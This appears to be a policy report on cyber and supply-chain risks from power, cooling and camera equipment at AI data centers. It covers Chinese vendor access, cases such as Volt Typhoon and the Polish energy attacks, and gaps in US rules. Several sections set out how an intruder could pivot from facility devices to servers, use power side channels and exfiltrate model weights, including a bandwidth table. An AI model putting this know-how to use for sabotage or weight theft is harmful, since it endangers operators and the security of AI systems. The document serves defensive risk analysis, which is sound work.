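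Supermarkets and data center owners both put cooling equipment online for remote maintenance. Supermarkets also do it because European rules require them to log temperatures and raise an alarm when these climb. But a closed shop may have nobody in it on a Sunday night, while a large data center has engineers on duty who can run a pump or chiller from its own panel. Servers, unlike frozen food, can also shut themselves down when they get too hot. The same attack on an AI site would most likely cause an outage of some hours, provided that staff realized the settings were false.

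### Flaws in the controllers and the software above them

Security researchers had warned about this kind of equipment well before the attack. In 2025 CISA published an advisory on three vulnerabilities in Danfoss refrigeration controllers. According to *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026), the security company Claroty later showed that a compromised controller could switch off the cooling while showing staff normal temperatures, and counted more than 2,700 of the devices exposed to the internet. Nobody has established whether the attackers in France used those flaws.

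False readings would be a serious problem in a data center, where operators watch the plant on a screen instead of walking past it. The chips' temperature sensors offer a partial remedy because they report through the servers, not the building-management system. An operator who compares the two sets of readings would see the racks getting hot while the plant appeared normal. The same kind of independent check protected the French blood stocks. It works only if the people who run the computers and the people who run the building look at each other's data.

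Copeland hired Armis, which had shown how to set a UPS on fire, to examine Copeland's E2 and E3 controllers, which manage refrigeration and other building systems. Bowman (2025) reports that Armis found 10 flaws. The French alert concerned a different Copeland product line, so these flaws do not explain the supermarket attack, but they suggest that such flaws are common in this class of device.

A flaw in the software that coordinates a whole building can do more harm than a flaw in one controller. An intruder who took over a system built on the Niagara Framework, an American product that had 13 critical vulnerabilities in 2025, could stop the chillers, slow the pumps and silence the alarms together, even if the machines came from different, careful manufacturers. If one building-management system controls both of a hall's duplicate cooling plants, the intruder could shut down both.

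What an intruder can do also depends on which machines the building-management system controls. A coolant distribution unit with its own controller can keep water moving through the racks after the building software fails or is compromised, as long as the unit ignores remote stop commands. If the software can switch the unit off, the cold plates can absorb the rack's heat for only a few seconds after the water stops.

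Most of this evidence concerns Western equipment. Researchers have published little about flaws in Chinese coolant distribution units and chillers. Few may have looked, because Chinese suppliers' documented role in cooling is largely in pipes and manifolds. Newer software would have closed some of the known holes in France, but an unchanged default password still works after an update, and Amir Preminger of Claroty warned that patching alone does not make it safe to leave a controller on the open internet.

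## Could cameras or the facility network help someone steal model weights?

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it, so rivals and foreign governments have a reason to steal the weights. They are stored in checkpoint files on storage servers and in the memory of the chips that run the model, not in cameras, UPS units or chillers. An intruder who controls a camera or a chiller still has to reach a server from there, gain permission to read the file, and send it out of the building.

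The file is also very large. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, while a password takes up perhaps 20 bytes. Cameras and power meters are poor tools for stealing a terabyte, but some of them could help an intruder get a password.

### How many Chinese cameras are in use

In September 2021 the review site Top10VPN searched for internet-connected cameras made by Hikvision and Dahua, the two largest Chinese camera makers. Its report, *Global Locations of Hikvision & Dahua Surveillance Cameras*, counts 6.3 million camera networks outside China, of which more than 11 percent, or about 700,000, are in the United States. *Dahua's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan* (Setiwaldi, 2023) attributes over 100,000 of the American networks to Dahua, which leaves roughly 600,000 for Hikvision. Each network is a single internet address that may serve many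 cameras, so the number of cameras is much higher.

Top10VPN's count comes from Shodan, a search engine for devices that anyone can reach from the internet. The count is a poor guide to data centers because it misses any that keep their cameras on a closed network. It is also five years old.

More recent figures come from JVSG, which makes software for planning camera systems and ranks brands by what its users choose. In the first half of 2026, Hikvision had 23.3 percent of the cameras chosen worldwide and Dahua had 10 percent, according to a&s Adria's *Hikvision Remains the Leading Video Surveillance Brand*. Hikvision led in Western Europe with 21 percent but came third in North America, behind Axis and Hanwha Vision. Its North American share was only 3.4 percent in 2023, according to *Popular CCTV Camera Brands*, where JVSG cautions that its users may not be typical of the market. The rankings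 also count planned cameras that customers may never have bought.

The US Department of Homeland Security estimated that hundreds of critical infrastructure organizations were using about 12,000 Chinese-made cameras in early 2024, according to a bulletin that ABC News obtained in early 2025. WHIO's *Internet-connected cameras made in China may be used to spy* reports this figure but also mentions "tens of thousands" of such cameras on critical infrastructure networks, without explaining the difference. In Ireland, one Dublin hospital confirmed that it had more than 400 Hikvision cameras, and the Department of Defence reportedly had 15, according to iHLS's *Widespread Use of Chinese-Made Surveillance Cameras Raises Security Concerns*. None of these figures counts data centers separately from other buildings.

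Any count of Chinese cameras is too low because other companies sell some of them under their own names, a practice called white labeling. Homeland Security estimated that the number of Chinese cameras on US networks grew by up to 40 percent between 2023 and 2024 despite federal restrictions, and thought white labeling was the likely reason. Legal sales could also explain some of the growth, because the FCC's 2022 rules blocked only new models. Many older ones stayed on the market until the agency's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026) restricted them too.

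Even a determined owner can struggle to find rebranded equipment. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), asked six US agencies to search for equipment from five listed Chinese companies, including Hikvision and Dahua. GAO's *Selected Agencies Have Taken Steps to Address Risks of Equipment* (2026) reports that four agencies found none on their networks, the Defense Department found three devices, and the Department of Energy found one possible match. But one official said that manufacturers were reluctant to share supply chain details, so the agency could not tell whether its devices contained parts from the listed companies. A data center owner who searches an inventory for "Hikvision" would likewise not learn whether other brands' devices contain Hikvision parts.

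### Flaws in the cameras

In June 2021 a security researcher who goes by Watchful_IP told Hikvision about a flaw in the web server built into many of its cameras. The server did not properly check incoming messages, so an attacker could hide commands in one and the camera would run them, without a password or any mistake by the owner. Hikvision (2021) rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and released a fix that September. An attacker could gain more control over the camera than its owner has, and possibly get into the internal network behind it, according to PortSwigger's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability in Hikvision security cameras could lead to network compromise*.

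Many owners did not install the fix. SecurityWeek reported in 2022 that more than 80,000 of the 285,000 Hikvision devices reachable from the internet were still vulnerable, including about 10,000 in the United States and 4,800 in Britain. Decoy devices run by the Shadowserver Foundation were still recording attempts to use the flaw on October 24, 2026, more than five years after the fix, according to GCVE's *CVE-2021-36260*.

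The flaw was probably an accident. Hikvision denies putting government backdoors in its products and quotes Watchful_IP, who found and reported the flaw, on whether it was one: "No, definitely NOT. You wouldn't do it like this." Watchful_IP later defended that judgment to a journalist in *Request for Comment response (CVE-2021-36260)*. An accidental flaw is just as dangerous for the owner, because any attacker can use it.

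Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026) lists five flaws that Iran-linked hackers tried to use against Hikvision and Dahua products in the Middle East. The makers have patched all five. One was in Hikvision's Integrated Security Management Platform. An intruder who took over this kind of software would not need to break into cameras one by one. Top10VPN describes another flaw, disclosed in 2022, that affected more than 400,000 Hikvision cameras, many of them too old to receive a fix.

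Some newer models have passed outside tests. In May 2026, one series of Hikvision cameras received a certificate under the European Union's cybersecurity scheme, according to ENISA's *Hikvision Network Camera Series iDS-2CD7x* (2026). The certificate covers only that series, and its testing level corresponds to attackers with basic skills and resources, well below those of a government.

A camera can also send data out even if it has no security flaw. Homeland Security wrote that Chinese cameras typically lack encryption and contact their manufacturer by default. In March 2024, cameras at a US oil and gas company communicated with servers in China, one of them "possibly associated" with a state-sponsored hacking group. The published account does not include what the cameras sent.

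### What a camera feed shows

A camera feed is most useful for planning a break-in. Over several weeks, an intruder could learn when guards change shifts, which doors staff prop open, what the badges look like, and which racks technicians visit most often. *The Remediation Gap in Civilian Camera Security* (Ruzic, 2026) describes how Israeli intelligence reportedly used Tehran's traffic cameras for years to learn the habits of the security detail guarding Iran's supreme leader. That was a large operation against a whole city, but the same method could work on a data center's smaller staff.

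An intruder who controlled a camera could also disable it or freeze its picture. A frozen picture would help a burglar reach a particular rack more than a live view would. The Department of Homeland Security warned that cameras connected to safety systems could also let someone suppress alarms or set off false ones.

A 4K camera would need a close view to read a password off a screen. Its picture is 3,840 pixels wide, and laptop text, which is about 3 millimeters tall, needs around 10 pixels of height to be legible. Each pixel can therefore cover no more than 0.3 millimeters, so the camera can view an area only about 1.2 meters wide. A camera that watches a 10-meter aisle cannot read a screen in it, but one with a motorized zoom might, if an intruder could point it at an operator's desk. Multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity, would make a password read this way much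 less useful.

A camera could not practically capture the weights themselves. A full screen of text shows about 5,000 characters, which is 2,500 bytes of raw data in hexadecimal. A terabyte of weights would fill 400 million screens. Filming one screen per second would take almost 13 years, and an employee would have to keep scrolling the whole time.

### The stolen logins at two Asian data center operators

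Criminals have stolen camera details from data centers before. In February 2023 the security company Resecurity reported that hackers had stolen login details from several data center operators, mainly China-based GDS and Singapore-based ST Telemedia Global Data Centres. The thefts dated from 2021 and affected around 2,000 customers, including Alibaba, Amazon and Apple, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Customer data stolen from GDS and STT GDC*. Resecurity's *Cyber Attacks on Data Center Organizations* (2023) traces one of the break-ins to a likely weakness in a helpdesk system linked to other applications.

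The hackers also took a list of about 30,000 security cameras. Data Center Dynamics reported that many had passwords such as "admin" or "admin12345". Resecurity, which got its evidence through contact with the thief, concluded that someone could have used the list to watch customers' equipment. It did not report that anyone had, and the operators did not respond to its questions about the cameras. Neither account names the cameras' brand, but it would have made little difference with passwords that weak.

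The support logins could have been more useful to a thief than the pictures. Customers of a shared data center use a support portal to register visitors, arrange deliveries and order "remote hands", in which the building's technicians work on their servers. Resecurity found that the hackers had looked into whether remote hands was available, and had taken over an email account that one operator used to register visitors. Someone with that access could try to have a technician plug in a device, or get an accomplice into the building under a false name.

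Both companies said customers' computers were never at risk. GDS said the affected application handled service tickets and maintenance reports, and that staff usually confirm requests offline before acting on them. ST Telemedia said its ticketing tool had no connection to its other corporate systems, and that the company had found no unauthorized access. Hackers did log in to at least five customer accounts, including one belonging to China's main foreign exchange and debt trading platform. GDS also admitted that in one case the password of a customer's former employee still worked.

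Resecurity could not link the hackers to any known group. The hackers put the data up for sale in January 2023, soon after GDS forced customers to reset their passwords, which suggests that they wanted money. Resecurity thought the sale might also have been a cover for government spying.

This case shows how a thief could find the right rack, and perhaps get someone to it. Large storage systems usually spread each file across many drives and encrypt them, so a single stolen drive would hold only an unreadable fragment of the model. A device plugged into a server would be more dangerous, because it could give the thief a lasting way into the network. An AI company that owns its building and employs its own technicians avoids the shared portal, though it may have a similar one for its contractors.

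### From the facility network to the servers

A hacker who starts with a facility device would have to move to the computers that hold the weights. Homeland Security said in its bulletin that an attacker could take the first step through a camera on an office network, using it for "initial access and pivot to other devices". GAO describes the same risk for any of the listed Chinese equipment that connects to an agency's network. A camera is a small computer, so an attacker who controls it can use it to scan every other machine it can reach.

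An attacker's next step depends on what else is on the same network. The most valuable target would be a server's management controller, a separate small computer built into most servers that lets staff restart the server, change its settings or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main processor is off. Resecurity listed these controllers, including HPE's iLO and Dell's iDRAC, among the hackers' most likely targets. They often share a management network with power strips, cooling monitors and other equipment that people rarely think of as sensitive. An attacker who moves from a camera to a power strip to a management controller could take control of the server, then look for credentials for the storage system.

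If an engineer uses the same password for the chiller's control panel and the servers, a hacker who steals it from the less protected system can try it on the other, even if no cable connects the two networks. Many companies also keep all their staff accounts in a single directory. An intruder in a building-management system that checks logins against that directory may be able to collect passwords as staff type them in.

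Attackers can also get in through vendors' service accounts. A cooling contractor needs access only to the chillers, but it is quicker to give the contractor a standing login to the whole network. Anyone who steals the password to such a login starts inside the firewall. There is no public sign that the French supermarket attackers went beyond the refrigeration controllers into the companies' other networks.

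Separating the camera and server networks removes the direct route to the weights. A hacked camera can then still reveal guard routines, but it can't scan the servers. A 2019 US Defense Department inventory gives a rare measure of how often organizations achieve this separation. It found more than 1,300 video surveillance devices from the listed Chinese companies, and more than 300 of them were connected to the department's IT network. The department rated over 40 percent of the connected devices as high risk because they were in secure spaces. In 2021 its officials discussed what to do about them but took no further action because they couldn't agree on a plan. An AI company may well do better, since it has fewer buildings and newer networks.

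Separation between the facility and server networks can also erode over time. An engineer's laptop may connect to both on the same day. Software that monitors chillers and servers also connects to both networks. Separation also relies on network switches, which can have serious flaws.

No public report appears to describe a theft of model weights that began with a camera, a UPS or a cooling system. Each step of such a theft would use ordinary hacking techniques but would also give defenders a chance to notice. The first step is often the easiest, and facility devices are attractive starting points mostly because few companies run security software on them.

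### Power and heat readings

Some information leaks without a break-in through side channels, which are indirect clues to what a computer is doing, such as the power it draws or the heat it gives off. Facility equipment measures both all day, and a manufacturer that offers cloud monitoring may receive the readings as part of the service.

Power readings can reveal what a data center is doing and roughly how many chips it holds. A large training run draws high and fairly steady power for weeks, with short dips when the chips pause to save a checkpoint and deeper ones when a fault stops the run. At a site that serves customers, power use rises and falls with their waking hours. Someone with the readings for a 100-megawatt hall could divide by about 1.4 kilowatts, a plausible figure for one chip and its share of the server, and estimate that the hall holds some 70,000 chips. The chip count and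 the length of the run give a rough estimate of the computing used to train a model, which many AI companies keep secret. Heat readings show the same patterns less sharply, because the water in a large cooling loop takes minutes to warm up.

A meter reading can't carry more information than its digits contain. A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so a meter that takes one 16-bit reading per second would need 500 billion seconds, or about 16,000 years, to record that much data, even if every digit of every reading revealed part of a weight.

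In practice, the power readings would reveal almost nothing about individual weights. A modern AI chip performs more than a quadrillion simple calculations per second, and a rack's meter measures the combined power use of dozens of chips and their fans, plus power losses. A meter that took 10,000 readings per second would cut the theoretical minimum time to about 19 months, but each reading would still average over some 100 billion calculations on every chip.

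Laboratory attacks that extract secrets from power use have much better conditions than an attacker reading a power meter on a UPS would. Researchers normally measure a single chip at close range while it repeats the same operation many times, and they usually target an encryption key of 128 or 256 bits. A one-terabyte model is about 30 billion times larger than a 256-bit key. The UPS meter is so much further from the chip than a laboratory probe that it probably couldn't recover even the key.

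Power readings might help someone who has already broken into the servers. Malicious software on a server could raise and lower the chips' workload in a pattern, and a hacked power strip on a separate network could record it. At one bit per second, sending a 256-bit key this way would take a little over four minutes, while sending a terabyte would take about 250,000 years.

### Getting a terabyte out

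A thief who can read the weights still has to move them. The table shows how long one terabyte takes at some plausible speeds.

| Way out | Assumed speed | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern in power use | 1 bit per second | 250,000 years |
| Connection sized for one camera's video | 4 megabits per second | 23 days |
| Cellular modem | 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| Ordinary office internet link | 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
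| Fast data center link | 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |

Facility equipment could make a difference in the middle rows. Security staff at an AI company may watch for large transfers from the storage servers to the internet, but a camera that uploads video all day looks normal. A cellular modem bypasses the company's firewall. Either could send out a stolen model within weeks, as long as the data can first get from the servers to the camera or modem. A modem inside a battery cabinet with no data connection to the servers can send only battery readings.

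Stolen or misused staff accounts are a more realistic route than cameras or facility equipment. Someone with a storage administrator's login can read the weights directly and may be able to send them over a fast link, and an administrator who decides to steal them already has that access. Facility equipment becomes a realistic route when it shares a network, passwords or a contractor's login with the servers. This depends on how the owner set up the site and can happen with equipment from any country. A separate camera system can help a burglar find the right rack or employee, but the burglar would still need a way to read the weights.

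## Does it matter that the maker is Chinese?

Most of the weaknesses described so far would exist whoever made the equipment, and the best-documented cases, the burning UPS and the French supermarket controllers, involved Western brands. Anyone who wants special treatment for Chinese equipment needs a further argument: that a maker under Beijing's authority is a danger in itself. This is vendor-origin risk, the risk that a maker, or a government with power over it, uses the equipment against its owner. The argument has five steps:

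1. The maker keeps access to the equipment for years after the sale.
2. The Chinese government can direct the maker to use that access.
3. The access can stay hidden until a crisis.
4. The effect would be worth the cost of exposure.
5. Owners could not recover quickly.

The conclusion needs all five, and each holds for some equipment and fails for the rest.

### Access and orders

The first step holds for any equipment with a cloud service, because the maker has access for as long as the owner keeps the link open, which may be the life of the machine. It fails for a transformer with no connected monitor or a machine with no outside link.

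Chinese law obliges companies to help the state's intelligence services, so Beijing could probably order a maker to switch off a customer's power equipment. There is no public record of it doing so. Deye's lockout of its own inverters shows that a maker can do this, though its motive was commercial. China's cutoff of Skydio's batteries shows that political pressure can reach a Japanese company's factory in China, but it affected only new deliveries, not batteries already in use.

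A government order matters only if it reaches the people who write the firmware or run the update server, and the country on the label is a poor guide to whether it would.

Other governments have pressured technology suppliers too. A commenter on Schneier's post about the 2025 inverter story cited Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that American and British intelligence agencies allegedly backdoored and pushed into an official standard. A Chinese data center owner has the same reason to distrust American equipment. Chinese equipment is different for an American AI company because the Chinese government could be on the other side in a war.

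### Volt Typhoon

The best public evidence of hostile intent concerns hackers, not manufacturers. The US government attributes the hacking group Volt Typhoon to the Chinese state. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies judge "with high confidence" that the group placed itself on office networks so that it could later move to operational technology and disrupt it. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, and some were in Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific with large military bases. Bamber and Shelley connect the campaign to a possible conflict over Taiwan in *Major Cyber Incident* (2026). They note that Microsoft had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with only medium confidence.

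The agencies inferred the purpose from the group's behavior. Spies normally copy documents, but Volt Typhoon stole administrators' passwords, explored its victims' networks and then did almost nothing except return to check that its access still worked. At one organization it probably copied the password database from three of the central login servers over four years. It had kept its access to some networks for at least five years, so a government can keep access hidden for a long time.

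The group usually got in through a flaw in an internet-facing router, firewall or remote-access gateway. It then obtained an administrator's password, used it to copy the organization's password database, and probably cracked the passwords offline. It used these to look for a way into the control systems, and also tried equipment vendors' default passwords. CISA warns that this access could have let the group manipulate the cooling in server rooms and, at some sites, reach the security cameras. In one confirmed case the group entered a control system and was in a position to enter a second. The agencies describe preparation for disruption, but no case in which the group had switched anything off.

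Volt Typhoon's campaign did not require Chinese equipment. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, has notified hundreds of victims of a later phase of the campaign. Volt Typhoon has compromised products from Cisco, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks, F5, Ivanti, Check Point, Netgear and TP-Link, among others. Of these companies, only TP-Link, which has Chinese origins, would worry a buyer who screens by country. Volt Typhoon hides its activity by routing traffic through a chain of hacked routers and other devices, and it can build a new chain in under two minutes. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reports that in August 2026 US authorities disrupted another Chinese operation, which used hacked internet-connected devices against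 the Department of Energy and power companies.

A government that could get into American networks by asking its manufacturers would have less need for such an effort, so the effort is weak evidence that Beijing lacks that option or doesn't trust it. The evidence is weak partly because American utilities mostly buy Western firewalls and routers, so there was often no Chinese maker to ask. Black Lotus Labs also looks for hacked devices, and it could miss a command from a manufacturer's own update server because the command would look like maintenance.

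### Weak passwords in Poland and the United States

On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms, an attacker struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, found the same entry point at every farm, a FortiGate, which is a combined firewall and remote-access gateway made by the American company Fortinet. These devices accepted logins from the internet with only a password. Operators in this industry commonly reuse passwords at several sites, so one stolen login may have worked at many of them.

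Once inside, the attacker mostly used default passwords. One let it load corrupted firmware onto Hitachi controllers, which link a farm to the grid operator. The attacker had put 240 meaningless bytes where the program starts, so the controllers restarted endlessly. Newer versions can check that firmware carries the maker's digital signature, but no farm had switched the check on, and a known flaw would have let the attacker get around it anyway. The attacker also deleted files on controllers from the Polish company Mikronika and locked operators out of communication units from Taiwan's Moxa. Where an operator's computer had a different password from the default, the attacker tried to break it, failed, and did no damage to that computer.

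The farms kept generating power, although the grid operators lost contact with them. CERT Polska thinks that the attacker could have interrupted generation, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the grid. At the heating plant, security software blocked the program meant to erase the computers.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a heating plant that serves 50,000 people. The attacker got in through a private APN, a closed part of a mobile phone network that a company uses for its own modems. A misconfiguration let any device on that network connect to any other. The attacker shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment, but the operators responded quickly and the heat stayed on. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack by this route, and found that the misconfiguration is common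 in Poland. A data center whose contractors connect to machines by cellular modem could have the same problem, even if the modems are properly documented.

Attackers needed even less skill against American water utilities in 2026. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory of seven US agencies, describes attacks since at least March on the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. The controllers came from the American company Rockwell, France's Schneider and Germany's Siemens. They were misconfigured and open to the internet, and the attackers connected to them with the makers' programming software. At one site, the attackers loaded a program that kept the equipment running but overrode its safe operating limits. Elsewhere, they disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns. The agencies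 had reported similar attacks by Shahid Kaveh, the unit whose leaders French prosecutors are investigating over the supermarket sabotage.

A larger wave of attacks began on July 27. Attackers locked operators out of Rockwell controllers by changing the passwords and network addresses, and some utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). *White House bans foreign-made equipment for power generation over cyber backdoor concerns* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attacks had reached at least 12 states by late August. CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems, many of them connected directly to cellular modems with no firewall, according to *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026). Officials had not blamed any country by then, though several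 experts suspected Iran. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks later reported that an Iran-linked group had spent 18 months preparing to tamper with such controllers. The group did not need an unknown flaw because the controllers were reachable from the internet, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026).

These cases show that an attacker can sabotage infrastructure without a maker's help, but they are a poor guide to what a government would do if it could get that help. Iran doesn't supply American utilities with controllers, so it had no maker to turn to and had to get in through poorly secured systems.

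They also show how much recovery times vary. In Braham, Minnesota, staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Nobody lost water, because the town's tower holds about two days' supply. CISA reported that other utilities had to run their plants by hand for long periods and tell residents to boil their water. An AI cluster has no comparable reserve, since its UPS batteries, if it has any, last for minutes.

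The maker's nationality matters most after an attack, when the owner needs the maker's help. Hitachi and Mikronika both worked with the Polish investigators, and Mikronika recovered some of the logs the attacker had tried to destroy. If the maker had taken part in the attack, or its government had forbidden it to help, the owner would need to get clean firmware, signing keys and spare parts elsewhere. In a war, the owner of Chinese equipment could face the same difficulty even if an unrelated criminal had done the damage.

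### Four routes for a capable state

A government that wants to disable a data center's power or cooling has roughly four ways to do it. It can have the maker tamper with the product, steal the key the maker uses to sign updates, exploit an ordinary flaw in whatever brand is installed, or recruit someone who works on the site. The ratings below are rough judgments based on the cases in this section and earlier ones, because nobody appears to have published measurements that would settle them.

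| Route | Cost to the attacker | Reach | Chance of detection before use | Deniability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering at the maker | Low for a government that can direct the maker, very high for others | Every unit of a model, or chosen shipments | Low for firmware, moderate for added hardware | Low |
| Stolen update key | High | Every unit that accepts remote updates | Low | Moderate |
| Ordinary flaw in any brand | Low to moderate | Sites that expose the product or fail to patch it | Moderate | High |
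| Insider or service technician | Moderate | One site, or one contractor's customers | Moderate | Moderate |

Tampering does not require a Chinese factory. Another commenter under Schneier's post mentioned Hezbollah members' pagers, which exploded in 2024 after Israel hid explosives in the batteries. Israel had no authority over an established pager maker and had to work hard to get inside the supply chain. A government that can give the manufacturer an order avoids most of that work, but the manufacturer and its government would immediately come under suspicion.

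Someone who steals a maker's signing key can produce firmware that its machines will accept as genuine, but still has to deliver it, normally by breaking into the maker's update server as well. In the SolarWinds attack, which became public in 2020, a Russian state group hid malicious code in an American company's software before the company signed it, so customers installed it themselves. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which published Bamber and Shelley, counts dozens of compromised organizations worldwide. Breaking into a supplier this way reaches as many machines as tampering by the maker itself, and it works whatever the supplier's nationality. The maker can also truthfully say that it was broken into. In Poland the attacker didn't need a key, because the controllers accepted unsigned firmware.

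Ordinary flaws and weak passwords are the easiest route to use and the hardest to trace to a government, which is why the known attacks use them. They work only on sites that have left something open. Insiders can get into a network with no outside connection, but an attacker has to find, persuade and trust each one, and a technician's badge leaves a record. A contractor can be a target without knowing it. In 2026 hackers breached Micro-Comm, which supplies the US water sector, and the company told its customers to change their passwords as a precaution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks*. The FBI told the company that the breach was opportunistic.

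A state that wants to damage one badly protected site quietly would therefore exploit an ordinary flaw, and the equipment's brand would hardly matter. Control of the maker is most useful to a state that wants to stop many well-protected sites at once and is willing to be blamed.

AI could change this ranking. In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren, Segal and Doshi write that AI tools can now find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them, but can also harden software on a large scale. If attackers benefit more, every brand becomes easier to break into and the maker's country matters less. If owners benefit more, they fix the ordinary flaws, and the maker's country matters more because the updates they accept from the maker become one of the few remaining ways in.

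### The sceptics' case

Sceptics first point to the lack of public proof. The 2025 reports of hidden radios provided none, and neither did the Department of Energy's later inspection of inverters. In August 2026 President Trump signed an order that restricted foreign grid equipment and warned of possible backdoors. Greig asked the White House what had prompted the order and got no answer.

The usual reply is that the proof may be classified. Governments do keep such findings secret, but outsiders can't check whether that is the case here, and the same reply could be used to defend a false claim. The Department of Energy's analysis is also some evidence against it, because the department had access to classified material, wrote for energy companies rather than the public, and still reported nothing definite about inverters. There could be secret evidence about other equipment, such as batteries.

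The sceptics' second argument is that a Chinese exporter would be ruined if a customer caught it planting a device. Suppose, for illustration, that the discovery of one planted device would cost China's power-equipment industry a quarter of its $37.4 billion in yearly exports, and that the chance of discovery in any year is one in ten. Planting devices would then cost the industry about $0.9 billion a year in expected lost sales, a lot to pay for an option that China might never use.

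The counterargument is that lost sales would matter less in a war. Trade between China and the United States might already have stopped, leaving Chinese makers few American sales to lose. They would still want to sell to the rest of the world, but a government at war might accept losing those sales.

This reply doesn't work for hidden hardware, because the maker has to install a secret radio years before the war and risk discovery in peacetime. It works much better for an ordinary update channel, which the owner knows about and has approved, and which contains nothing incriminating until the maker sends a harmful update. Fear of exposure is therefore a poor reason to trust a live connection to a server in China, though it is a good reason to doubt stories about planted devices.

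Sceptics also suspect protectionism, and some of the loudest warnings do come from competitors. Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council told DW that control of about 10 gigawatts of solar capacity would be enough to cause major disruption to Europe's grid, and that Chinese makers had supplied hardware for more than 220 gigawatts. An attacker would therefore need to control less than a twentieth of that capacity. Podewils described the extra cost of European inverters, about 2 percent by an EU official's estimate, as "an insurance fee". His members would benefit from those sales, but that doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, and 2 percent is a small cost even if the threat is remote. The same reasoning is harder to apply to large transformers, where avoiding Chinese suppliers may mean a year's delay.

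### What is different about an AI cluster

An attacker has to control thousands of machines in many places to black out a region through solar inverters, while a large AI cluster is on a single campus. WilmerHale's lawyers call data centers "distinctively attractive targets" because they hold concentrated data and advanced chips that the US tries to keep from its adversaries, and because an outage can spread widely.

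The small number of AI data centers helps both attackers and defenders. Factories often build large transformers and UPS units to order, so a maker may know which campus a unit is going to and could tamper with only that unit. Inspecting ordinary stock would then find nothing. But an operator with 100 UPS units can open several, compare the firmware on all of them and watch their traffic, which is impossible for a million rooftop inverters.

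A rival could also want to delay an AI project in peacetime, not only during the crisis over Taiwan that people usually imagine. Ferren and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China in AI by months. If they are right, delaying the right company by a few months would matter a great deal. There appears to be no public evidence that any government has tried to cause such a delay through power or cooling equipment.

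Such a delay would also be hard to achieve. A company that loses a share *f* of its computing for *T* days loses *f* × *T* days of its total computing. If it had five equal sites and lost one for 95 days, as long as the full recovery in Daejeon took, it would lose 19 days of computing. To lose 90 days, it would need that site to stay down for 450. The real delay could be shorter, because the company would move its most important work to the other four sites, or longer, if the stopped site was the only one large enough for a particular training run. An attacker who could stop all five would need to keep them down for only 90 days, so five campuses with the same make of UPS and the same update server are a far better target than five with different ones.

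Anyone causing a delay in peacetime would also want it to look like an accident. If equipment failed after an update from its Chinese maker, investigators would suspect the update first. It would be safer for the attacker to burn out equipment through an ordinary intrusion or make the damage look like a technician's mistake, and neither requires Chinese equipment. In a war, the attacker would have less reason to hide, and the maker's access would be most useful.

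The risk from a Chinese maker is greatest, relative to other risks, at the best-run sites. A water utility with a default password on an open modem has more urgent problems than whether its controllers are Chinese-made. An AI company that has changed its passwords, patched its equipment and taken its controls off the internet has dealt with the attack methods that worked in Poland and Minnesota. If it still lets a supplier in China send firmware to every UPS on the campus, that connection may be the easiest remaining way to stop the cluster.

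## Which laws cover this equipment, and what do they leave out?

The United States appears to have no law written for the power, cooling and control equipment in data centers. Federal agencies have made rules for the high-voltage grid, surveillance cameras and inverters, and each covers some of the equipment at an AI data center. The Commerce Department drafted restrictions on Chinese equipment in data centers, but the Trump administration put them on hold in early 2026.

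### The 2020 order and the shelved data center rule

On May 1, 2020, President Trump declared an emergency over the bulk-power system, the high-voltage grid and the power plants it needs. Executive Order 13920 let the Secretary of Energy prohibit the purchase and installation of certain equipment from foreign adversary countries for one year, according to the Federal Register's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Ensuring the Continued Security* (2021). The secretary issued a prohibition in December 2020 that took effect on January 16, 2021.

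President Biden took office four days later and suspended the ban. T&D World's *Trump blocks some foreign made grid equipment in US citing national emergency* reports that Biden later revoked the ban, arguing that the country needed a longer-term plan, and used the Defense Production Act to increase domestic transformer production. Project Finance's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* says the 2020 order was unclear about what it prohibited and was never fully implemented.

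The order may still have changed what utilities buy. Wood Mackenzie says they have avoided Chinese transformers since an earlier federal ban, presumably this one.

The Commerce Department's plan was the only one of these measures aimed at data centers. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the Trump administration had shelved restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for US data centers ahead of a planned April meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. The administration also shelved measures against Chinese telephone companies, TP-Link routers, and Chinese electric trucks and buses.

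Reuters did not specify which data center equipment the plan covered, so it may have included servers and network gear but not chillers. Two of its unnamed sources said the shelved measures were meant to keep Beijing away from sensitive American data and out of internet-connected systems from which it could sabotage infrastructure. The concern about sabotage would apply to a UPS as much as to a router.

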